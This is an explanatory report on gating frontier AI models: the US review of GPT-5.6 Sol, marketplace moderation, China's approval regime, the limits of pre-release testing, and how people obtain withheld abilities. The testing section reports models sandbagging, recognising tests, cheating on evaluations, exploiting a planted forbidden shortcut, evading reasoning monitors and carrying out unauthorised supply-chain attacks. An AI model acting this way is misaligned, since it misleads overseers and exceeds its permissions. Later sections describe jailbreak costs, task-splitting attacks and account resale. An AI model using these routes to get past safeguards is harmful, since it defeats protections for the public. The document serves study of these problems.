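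Accounts differ on how much say the government had over the 20 partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says their "participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent a list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved them. In a memo quoted by The Decoder, Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The memo is better evidence of what OpenAI believed, because Altman was explaining the arrangement to people who had to work with it.

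OpenAI complied with the restriction because it thought this was the surest way to a wide release within weeks, but it objected publicly. It did not want such a process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and defenders.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light", and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. A White House official disputed the term "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases.

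The official was right about the order, which gives nobody the power to grant permission. But two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the Commerce Department had used a different legal power, export controls, to force Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI could therefore see what might happen to a company whose model worried officials. On the day of the preview, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 again to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

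The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of Trump, argues that this implicit threat makes the scheme voluntary in name only. Its politics are a reason to check the claim, but the main evidence comes from OpenAI, which publicly gave up a launch it wanted because the government asked. The request was enough to hold back a major model for about two weeks and to limit its first users to a group the government knew by name, though one case can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

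Nobody has published evidence that the delay prevented any harm. Before the preview, OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks, and that it did not reach the most serious level in the company's risk framework. The government's test results are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the extra testing led to changes in the model or confirmed what OpenAI had said.

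### The August framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the start of August and discussed it with technology companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes some of its contents, citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy. The framework would focus on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and would not apply to open-source or open-weight models.

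Open models were less capable than the best American ones in August, so the exemption spared less dangerous models a review. It also avoided burdening small developers. The exemption is harder to defend in the longer term, because access to a model can't be restricted once its developer has published the weights. A review before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a hosted one, and the exemption is safe only while open models remain less capable than the level that made officials worry about Mythos. Even without the exemption, a voluntary American scheme would have little influence over the Chinese companies that publish many of the open models.

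It is also unclear which companies take part. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting models for review, and the White House was urging Meta to do the same. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in late August, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that the NSA had a key role in the testing but that its deputy director did not name the participating companies.

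CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed what outsiders did not know, including whether a company that joins the scheme may still show its models to other governments. This matters to countries such as the United Kingdom, whose AI Security Institute also tests models before release.

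The most recent change affects the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. If the testers answer to the people negotiating with a model's developer, the developer may wonder whether a bad result reflects the model or the negotiations.

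By the end of 2026, the government had a review process that companies were using. Its threshold, list of participants and findings were not public.

### Stores for models

Most AI models are released outside these schemes, by developers who upload them to websites where anyone can find them. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) studied how Hugging Face, Civitai and GitHub, which mainly hosts program code, deal with harmful uploads. They argued that models are among the hardest things platforms have had to moderate, because a model is both content and an open-ended tool. It may contain illegal or private material from its training data, and it can produce an unlimited amount of new material that the platform will never see. The sites mainly relied on licences that forbid certain uses, limits on who can download a model, automated scans, and rules worked out in public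 with users. Gorwa and Veale considered all of these useful but limited.

Hugging Face, the largest public library of open-weight models, uses a blocklist, whereas Apple approves apps before listing them. Anyone with an account can upload a model without prior review, and the site acts afterwards if the model breaks its rules. It scans uploaded files for malware, which protects downloaders' computers but does not show what the model will write or draw.

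A model's author can also gate the files, so that users have to log in, share their contact details and sometimes accept the author's terms before downloading them. The author can approve every request automatically or decide on each one by hand. Meta gated Llama 2 this way. Gating lets the author see who downloaded the files, but it has no effect on anyone who gets copies from those people.

In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded a language model called GPT-4chan to Hugging Face. He had trained it on posts from an internet forum notorious for racist abuse. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled downloads, but by then other people had copies.

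Civitai mainly hosts models that generate images, and many of its uploads are small add-ons that teach a larger model to draw a particular style, character or person. For years it allowed add-ons for real people but banned sexual images of them. It could enforce that ban on its own site, but users could download an add-on and combine it with a model that draws pornography. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people altogether, under pressure from its payment processors. The processors had no formal role in approving models, but Civitai could not easily do business without them.

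OpenAI's GPT Store, which opened in January 2024, resembled Apple's store more closely. It offered "GPTs", versions of ChatGPT that other people had customised with instructions, documents and connections to outside services. Creators had to verify their name or website before listing one publicly. OpenAI enforced its rules through automated checks, human reviewers and user reports. The rules banned GPTs made for romantic companionship, but "girlfriend" chatbots appeared within days of the opening.

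These failures were easier to correct than those on the other sites. A GPT ran on OpenAI's servers and kept the underlying model's refusals, so its author could not use it to unlock abilities that OpenAI withheld. When OpenAI removed a GPT, the GPT stopped working for everyone. Removing an app from Apple's store or a model from Hugging Face does not disable copies that people already have.

Shevlane suggested a shared host that would keep many developers' models on its own servers and employ experts to decide who could use which abilities. Hugging Face and Civitai also host many developers' models, but they let users download the weights and leave most decisions about access to the developers.

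The table compares the gates by what they check, who has to pass them and whether the gatekeeper can take access back.

| Gate | Run by | Checks | Compulsory for | Can access be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Cyber | OpenAI | User and use | Customers who want fewer refusals on security work | Yes |
| Glasswing and the verification programmes | Anthropic | User and use | Customers who want Mythos models or fewer safeguards | Yes |
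| Classifiers on Fable models | Anthropic | Use | Every Fable user outside a special programme | Yes, for a single request or a whole account |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other agencies, with developers | Software, then the first users | Nobody, officially | Not under the order, though the government has used export controls |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June to July 2026 | OpenAI, at the government's request | User | Everyone who wanted the model before its public launch | Yes |
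| Hugging Face | The site and each model's author | Software, and users of gated models | Uploaders, and users of gated models | New downloads only |
| Civitai | The site, under pressure from payment companies | Software | Uploaders | New downloads only |
| GPT Store | OpenAI | Software and use | Authors who want a public listing | Yes |

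## What has China's approval requirement for AI services done?

China has required official approval for many public AI services since 15 August 2023, nearly three years before the US set up its voluntary review. The requirement has let officials remove unapproved chatbots from app stores and keep a list of who runs which model, and the industry has still grown quickly. Officials designed the rules mainly to control political and other unlawful content, so their record provides little evidence about how approval affects the risks of hacking or biological weapons.

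### Who has to file

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who uses AI to generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including through an API. If the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The measures do not define that phrase, but it likely covers a chatbot that will discuss the news with anyone.

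Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. A bank can run a chatbot for its own staff without filing, and a laboratory can train a model of any ability if it keeps the model in-house. By contrast, whether the American review covers a model depends on the model's hacking ability.

"Filing" works as approval. According to Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, the authorities get access to a model before launch and run their own tests on it. Companies with their own models file with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Apps that only call a model someone else has filed go through a simpler registration with the regulator's local office.

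After launch, providers must also stop any unlawful content they find, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. If users break the law with the service, providers must warn them, limit what they can do or cut them off, and report them.

### What the test measures

TC260, a national standards committee, issued the first detailed instructions for the security assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which set the pass marks. The Standardization Administration of China kept those marks in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but Bit Wise expected it to become binding in practice.

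Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image or promoting pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. In the table, "clean" means free of the listed risks.

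| What the developer tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% clean |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% clean |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

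Filtering starts before training, when the developer samples each source of data, such as a website. The developer may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is unlawful or "unhealthy".

The developer then writes at least 2,000 test questions of its own and updates them every month. It needs at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each other risk. The questions that the model should refuse must cover the political and discrimination risks but need not cover the others.

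The last row of the table makes it harder for a developer to pass the test by having the model refuse anything to do with China. The questions that the model should answer cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", and it has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

A greater weakness is that developers assess their own models. They may hire an outside tester, but Bit Wise reports that essentially none had done so. The standard's question tests do not require prompt jailbreak attempts, so a model could pass and still answer a forbidden question when a user rewords it. Bit Wise also cites an anonymous Beijing tech worker who thinks companies could train on forbidden data and hide it from the regulator.

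The authorities check such self-assessment with their own tests, although it is unclear how closely those tests follow the standard. Provincial offices often ask for more than the published minimum. NetEase, which sells compliance services, advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%. But Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

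### How app stores enforce it

On 1 August 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 apps offering ChatGPT-style services from its Chinese store. TechNode's *Apple widely removing generative AI apps from China's App Store* (2023) quotes Apple's notice to developers, which attributed the removal to "orders by the Chinese government". Shen's *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China* reports that one of the apps, ChatGAi Plus, had been ninth on the paid chart.

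Apple relied partly on a rule already in force on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for AI-generated or AI-altered media. According to Gizmodo, it told the developer of OpenCat that the app was "associated with ChatGPT", which had no permit in China. Many of the other removed apps also appeared to rely on ChatGPT. Apple removed Spark too, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, but it was back the next morning after what iFlytek called an update. An app built on ChatGPT would have had to replace its model to fix the problem.

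Apple was checking for a permit, which a reviewer can look up. That is much easier than testing what a model will produce, which Apple failed to do with the nudify apps. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its latest notice on the register, says apps must show the name and filing number of their model in a prominent place or on their product page. But the number proves only that the named model once passed, so a dishonest developer could display it and use a different model.

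Other stores have added their own checks. Huawei's store now checks AI apps for their filing and for labels on AI-generated content, according to *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a report on an enforcement campaign by Xinhua, China's state news agency. A second Xinhua report, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), says the stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo also retest samples of the apps they already list. Retesting could reveal that an app has changed since approval, which checking its filing number would not.

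Apple has also had to file. The regulator listed its AI features, Apple Intelligence, for iPhones in July 2026. It listed them for tablets and laptops in November, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026), so approval for one kind of device did not cover the others.

### The register and the 2026 campaign

By 31 October 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted filings for 1,245 services, and its local offices had registered 955 apps or functions that call a filed model. The earlier figures in the table come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the 2024 totals are calculated by subtraction.

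| Date | Services filed | Apps and functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The regulator accepted about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in 2026, so approvals have not fallen as demand has grown. But because these figures leave out providers that failed, gave up or never applied, they don't show how strict the requirement is.

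The enforcement figures suggest that many products never properly went through the approval process. In April 2026 the regulator began a campaign against models without the required filing, weak safety filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. Xinhua reported that by early July officials had dealt with over 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. That is more than six times the number of services and apps on the register in October. Xinhua does not break the total down by fault, so it is unclear what share had skipped filing.

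The second phase targeted what people made with AI, such as fake disaster footage, impersonations of public figures and disturbing videos aimed at children. By 2 September, officials had dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps and 49,000 accounts, and had removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content, according to Xinhua. Approval before launch had therefore left officials a great deal to do afterwards. The totals don't show whether harmful content became rarer, because there is no count of what remained.

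### Foreign models and private copies

The apps Apple removed in 2023 had been one way to reach a foreign model. A developer with access to ChatGPT could build an app around it and sell the answers to people in China. Resellers can still sell access through a website or a private chat group. Customers can also use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends internet traffic through a server in another country, though Apple has removed VPN apps from its Chinese store at the government's demand.

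Article 20 of the measures provides for "technical measures", which in practice means blocking, against foreign services that break Chinese rules. OpenAI also does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so users there have to get around both the government's blocking and the company's own restrictions. The number who do is hard to estimate because they have good reason to keep quiet.

Running a private copy of a Chinese open-weight model is a simpler way to get around the requirement. The measures cover services that generate content for the public and contain no rule on publishing a model's weights. A private copy also lacks much of what the Standardization Administration of China requires of a service, including filters on users' questions, staff who monitor the answers, and the suspension of users who repeatedly ask for forbidden content.

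Some of the control is in the model's weights. The 90% pass mark applies to what the model produces before any outside filter changes it, so developers have a reason to train acceptable answers into the model. A private copy can therefore still avoid political subjects until somebody retrains it. Control can also come from a separate filter that reads the model's output. A reader commenting on Bit Wise's article said DeepSeek's chatbot began to answer a sensitive question, then deleted the whole answer. One anecdote is weak evidence, but it matches how such a filter would behave.

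For AI that runs on a phone or tablet, the standard requires filters on the device itself. Users must activate the service through official channels, and a security module must keep logs and check the output against a list of keywords, which updates whenever the device goes online. A manufacturer that wants to sell phones in China will comply, but a hobbyist running downloaded weights on a home computer has no reason to install such a module.

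### Hacking and biological weapons

Like Bit Wise, legal scholars read the measures as chiefly addressing the safety of information content (Zou, *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*). The 2024 document from TC260 told providers to pay attention to AI that could write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for either. Bit Wise noticed that the draft of the national standard dropped that reference, and neither danger is among the 31 risks in the final version. An official could perhaps fit some cases under terrorism, national security or content prohibited by law, but developers don't have to write test questions about either danger.

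The pass marks would also be too loose for such dangers. A model can pass while answering up to 5% of the questions it should refuse. If each new wording of a request had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried ten wordings would have a 40% chance of getting at least one answer. That may be tolerable for offensive remarks, which do limited damage, but a single leak of a working method for making a pathogen more dangerous could be enough to cause serious harm.

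Sampling the training data has a similar limit. It measures how common unlawful material is, so it can miss the most dangerous technical material, which is rare. If one item in a million gave useful instructions for a weapon, a random sample of 4,000 would have a 0.4% chance of including one. Software that scans a tenth of the data could find more, but only if somebody had set it to look for such instructions.

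Chinese companies do some work on cyber misuse anyway. Xinhua credits MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, with detecting and blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software, but gives no figures. There is therefore no measurement of whether compulsory approval in China reduces hacking or biological misuse. China's experience does show that a government can make a whole market of public services undergo a test, though not whether a more relevant test could be written.

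### Growth under approval

Defenders of compulsory approval can point out that China's AI industry grew very fast under it. China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, up from about 249 million a year earlier (Cao, *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users*, 2026). In the first half of 2026, people founded 55,000 generative AI companies, 28% more than in the first half of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*). Investors put over 95 billion yuan into Beijing's AI companies in the same six months (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing*, 2026).

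This is strong evidence that an industry can grow when its products need approval before launch. It is weaker evidence that approval did little to slow growth, since nobody knows how fast the industry would have grown without it. Companies have complained about parts of the process. In 2024, Alibaba argued for loosening the rules on training data and shifting more of the control to what models produce. The exemption for private use also meant that many businesses didn't have to file.

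Approval may even have helped the companies that got it. ChatGPT, the best-known foreign chatbot, had no permit, so Chinese developers could compete for hundreds of millions of users largely without facing it. A country that approved both domestic and foreign services under the same rules should not expect its own developers to benefit this way.

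## What can a reviewer learn about an AI model before release?

A reviewer can prove that an AI model is able to do something dangerous, but not that it is unable to. Tests before release also show how hard the safeguards are to get past, but only for the attacks tried and the version of the model tested.

An app is easier to review than an AI model because its developer wrote each function, so even a hidden one is somewhere in the code. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on regulating AI through tests, points out that developers do not make the strongest models by understanding specific abilities and building them in. The abilities come from training, and the developer finds out what they are by giving the model tasks.

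One success shows that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may have it too. If a model can carry out a certain attack in only 5% of attempts, a tester who tries ten times will probably see only failures, while a criminal who tries 100 times will almost certainly succeed at least once. The test may also be at fault. Researchers at AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, note that bugs can make a model fail, and that better tools or instructions can improve its performance after training.

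### With and without safeguards

Testers want to know what the model can do without its safeguards and how well the safeguards hold. Developers publish their answers in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both questions for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which are the same model with looser and tighter safeguards, respectively.

Anthropic measured Mythos 5.1's ability by giving it a set of crashes in the Firefox browser, caused by flaws that the next version fixed. The model had to turn them into attacks that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, including its sandbox, so the 98% success rate does not show how often the model could take over an ordinary user's computer.

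To test Fable 5.1's safeguards, a contractor called Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to make the model reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws. The testers found no universal jailbreak (a trick that works on many tasks) and got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, they split a forbidden task into requests that each looked harmless. Four of those sessions produced a working attack, but only after a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well on their own. Running the same tasks on the weaker model alone would test this.

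### AISI's test of Mythos Preview

AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview before its release in April 2026, and published further results in May. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the two kinds of hacking test the institute uses. In the first, the model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a set of self-contained tasks. In the second, it attacks a "cyber range", a simulated company network with no active defenders, starting from a foothold inside it.

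In one range, The Last Ones, the model has to complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The May results do not include the hours AISI's staff spent.

After the pre-release test, AISI received a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development. This version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. A reviewer who had approved the first version would have approved a model less capable at hacking than the one that soon existed under the same name.

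### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* uses the term in its title for a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model that detects a test could deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or appear more cooperative than it is.

Test awareness has already made some results unusable. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding full results from tests that put Claude Haiku 4.5 in invented situations where it might blackmail or try to kill someone. The model often wrote that it was in a test, and Anthropic suspected that it had also recognised tests without mentioning them. Anthropic reported significantly more such remarks from the later Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models, but only modest effects on behaviour so far. Neither statement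 gives a percentage, and even an exact count of the remarks could miss cases where a model recognised a test without writing that it had.

The evidence on sandbagging is more limited. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in tests without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade them, so the result doesn't show that Astra does this unprompted. The nudify apps that hid from Apple's reviewers contained a trigger that somebody had written and an investigator could look for, but a model can behave differently in tests without one.

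One remedy is to make tests resemble real work. OpenAI simulated Astra's performance on more than 54,000 coding tasks taken from its staff's use, and found about half as many serious departures from instructions as with GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's customers may use the model differently.

Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in which agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had open internet access and some safety filters were off. In July 2026 AISI found that agents had acted against real people and organisations, and it paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it was ready to resume most of its testing only around the end of September. Tighter limits on internet access make such tests safer, but less like an attack by someone with no such limits.

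Models can also inflate their scores by breaking a test's rules. AISI found this kind of cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. TNW's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that no model had yet got past the manual review behind AISI's published results, but that AISI doubted such review would keep up.

### Abilities that appear later

Testers miss some abilities because they stop too early. A model processes text in small units called tokens, and testers usually limit how many it may use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, describes what happened when researchers raised the limit.

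With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could complete, with 80% reliability, hacking tasks that take a person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, that rose to about four hours. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. Someone who spent more on running the same model could therefore get abilities that a cheaper test had missed, and doing so costs less as computing gets cheaper. A larger budget does not help on every task. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

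New tests can also reveal behaviour that earlier ones missed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test designed after an incident involving Hugging Face. The test gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, made a substantial effort to exploit the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts. OpenAI published that figure in September, about two months after launching GPT-5.6 Sol with the government's blessing.

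Astra made no such attacks, but OpenAI warned that this did not show that it would respect every limit in real use. Later that month AISI reported that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The results come from different tests, so they do not contradict each other, but a reviewer who had seen only OpenAI's would have had a better impression of Astra than one who had seen both.

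### Benchmarks that have become too easy

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that loses much of its value once models solve nearly all of them, which researchers call saturation. The longest task in AISI's self-contained collection takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a 2.5-million-token limit. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate how long a task the newest models could complete.

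Developers have had the same problem. Anthropic retired a hacking benchmark called CyberGym and called the result of a test on influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated. OpenAI dropped two tests of whether instructions hidden in documents or web pages could hijack a model. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that measures AI abilities, expects many benchmarks based on human performance to stop being useful as models become very good.

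A perfect score still shows that a model can do the test's hardest task, which may be enough reason to restrict it. It doesn't show how much more the model can do, or which of two models with perfect scores is more dangerous. In February AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models could handle was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would get perfect scores on a test with tasks four times too long for them in just over nine months, and Mythos Preview had already beaten the trend. The NSA will need to replace its classified benchmark often for the same reason.

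### What a 30-day review can settle

The US government's window of up to 30 days is long enough to establish that a model can do certain things, because a single success, such as breaking into a realistic network, is enough to show it. Reviewers can also find safeguards that fail against well-known tricks, and compare the model with earlier ones on the same tasks.

Testers can't match the variety of what users will try after release. Twenty testers working 40 hours a week would put in about 3,400 hours in 30 days. If a million people then used the model for an hour a day, and one in a thousand of them spent that hour trying to break the safeguards, those users would pass the testers' total on the fourth day. The testers would be more skilled on average, but a single user who succeeded could share the method with everyone else.

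Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the government restricted it on 12 June because of a jailbreak that helped with hacking, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after dealing with the jailbreak.

Automated testing can make up some of the difference. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A reviewer would need nearly 1,000 of the same chips running day and night to do that within 30 days. Even this search would cover only the safeguards the developer had finished by then.

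### After approval

Apple's signature ties its approval to one exact copy of an app, though a server can still change what the app shows. A reviewer could record a hash of a model's weights and check later that nobody had altered them. But the hash would not cover the instructions, filters and tools used with the weights, which can also affect the model's answers. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 gave an unacceptable answer to 5.3% of harmful requests when it had no standing instructions from Anthropic. Adding the instructions used in Anthropic's own chatbot lowered that to 0.5% without any change to the weights.

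New products can also give an approved model more to do. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and by 29 September it had added "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An agent that acts all day without supervision carries different risks from a chatbot that answers questions, so each needs its own review. Providers also update the models themselves. OpenAI cautions that its comparison scores for models already on sale may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

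Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can undo safeguards from the original training. AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The method worked and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but its effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

The provider of a hosted model can keep testing it after release and respond to what it finds. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, and Anthropic repaired Fable 5 for every user at once. NIST, the US standards agency, has agreements with developers that allow government testing before and after release. But OpenAI found that models like Astra could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, at least when testers pushed them to.

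*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, stresses that developers cannot recall downloaded weights. In July the US government's testing centre, CAISI, assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that was already public. CAISI's findings could warn people about the model, but they could not remove existing copies. A reviewer of an open-weight model should therefore fine-tune it and strip out its safeguards before deciding whether to approve it, because some users will do the same after release.

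### The case for imperfect tests

*Declare and Justify* recommends that regulation based on tests require developers to halt if tests show unacceptable danger, or if they cannot justify the assumptions behind reassuring results. It also concludes that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well, so a regulator who applied the rule today might have to stop most work on the strongest models. Supporters may welcome that, but it goes far beyond reforming how models are tested.

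The best argument for weaker tests is that they find vulnerabilities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with identifying dozens before models were released, and the UK government says developers use such findings to strengthen their safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found weaknesses in every system the institute had tested, but the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed 40-fold. Measuring that difference is useful even though neither model was secure.

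Tests also leave a record for later comparison. AISI noticed the jump in Mythos Preview's hacking ability because it had results from the earlier version. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores after finding a mistake in its set-up, and outsiders could see the correction because the original scores were public.

This record has gaps when developers decline to take part. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to take part for the second time in a month. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of a legal power to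 demand models among ten gaps in British AI safety policy.

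## How do people get the abilities an AI gate withholds?

People can try to get a withheld ability from the AI company's own model, through a prompt jailbreak or an account they shouldn't have. Otherwise they need a substitute, which they might train, steal or download. Providers can close most routes into a hosted model once they notice them, but they can't withdraw weights that are already public. Threat reports from early 2026 suggest that most criminals still preferred commercial models, although use of downloaded ones was growing.

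### The price of a prompt jailbreak

A successful prompt jailbreak gives the user almost everything the safeguards block. AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by late 2025, and the answers these produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Some models have become harder to jailbreak. AISI tested two models released six months apart, and an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first and over seven hours to jailbreak the second, a 40-fold difference. The expert used a technique that was already public on the first model but had to invent one for the second, which AISI thinks would have taken a novice far longer. Both tests were about biological misuse, which companies guard against more heavily than almost anything else. AISI often found it much easier to get a model to answer other kinds of harmful request, and more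 capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak.

Cybersecurity safeguards may have been catching up by 2026. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that the final version worked.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI measured how much it cost to jailbreak four leading models with a toolkit that automatically combines known tricks. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. Finding one that worked in every field cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, and finding one for hacking alone cost $24. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took less than $300. FAR.AI found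 none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using the same method would have to spend more than $14,000.

These are the costs of searching with FAR.AI's tools, and nobody is selling jailbreaks at those prices. A beginner without the toolkit might spend more. An expert would probably do better, since expertise increased the number of working jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. Even $14,000 is a small expense for a government or a successful ransomware gang. The figures don't measure how often people succeed in practice, because an attacker who sends thousands of suspicious prompts may lose the account before finding a jailbreak that works.

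Providers could fix these weaknesses. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class with a known defence, so the cheap jailbreaks of July 2026 mostly reflect how much each company had spent on safeguards.

### Other people's accounts

An account bought from a reseller helps people who are banned by the provider, live in a country it doesn't serve, or don't want their names attached to their prompts. The account usually has the same safeguards as any other, so they still need a jailbreak to get forbidden answers. An account with trusted access is more valuable because the provider has already relaxed the model's refusals for it.

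People actively trade ordinary accounts. Sophos, a security company, has seen sellers on underground markets offer shared accounts and brokered API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. An API key is a code that lets a program use a hosted model. The sellers were new to those markets, but their posts quickly attracted interest. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a more professional version, in which attackers register accounts automatically, hide behind intermediary services, switch to a new account when they reach a usage limit, and abuse free trials to keep costs down.

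Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on resale. It does not sell access to Claude in China, so customers there use proxy services that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), one such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. Anthropic responded by tightening checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. Educational accounts and security research programmes exist to give deserving users easier access, so the tighter checks also make access harder for honest students and researchers.

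A provider can close any reseller's account it identifies, but stopping resale altogether would require identity checks that a reseller can't pass thousands of times. Such checks would also keep out some people with good reasons for privacy.

### Outsiders using Mythos Preview

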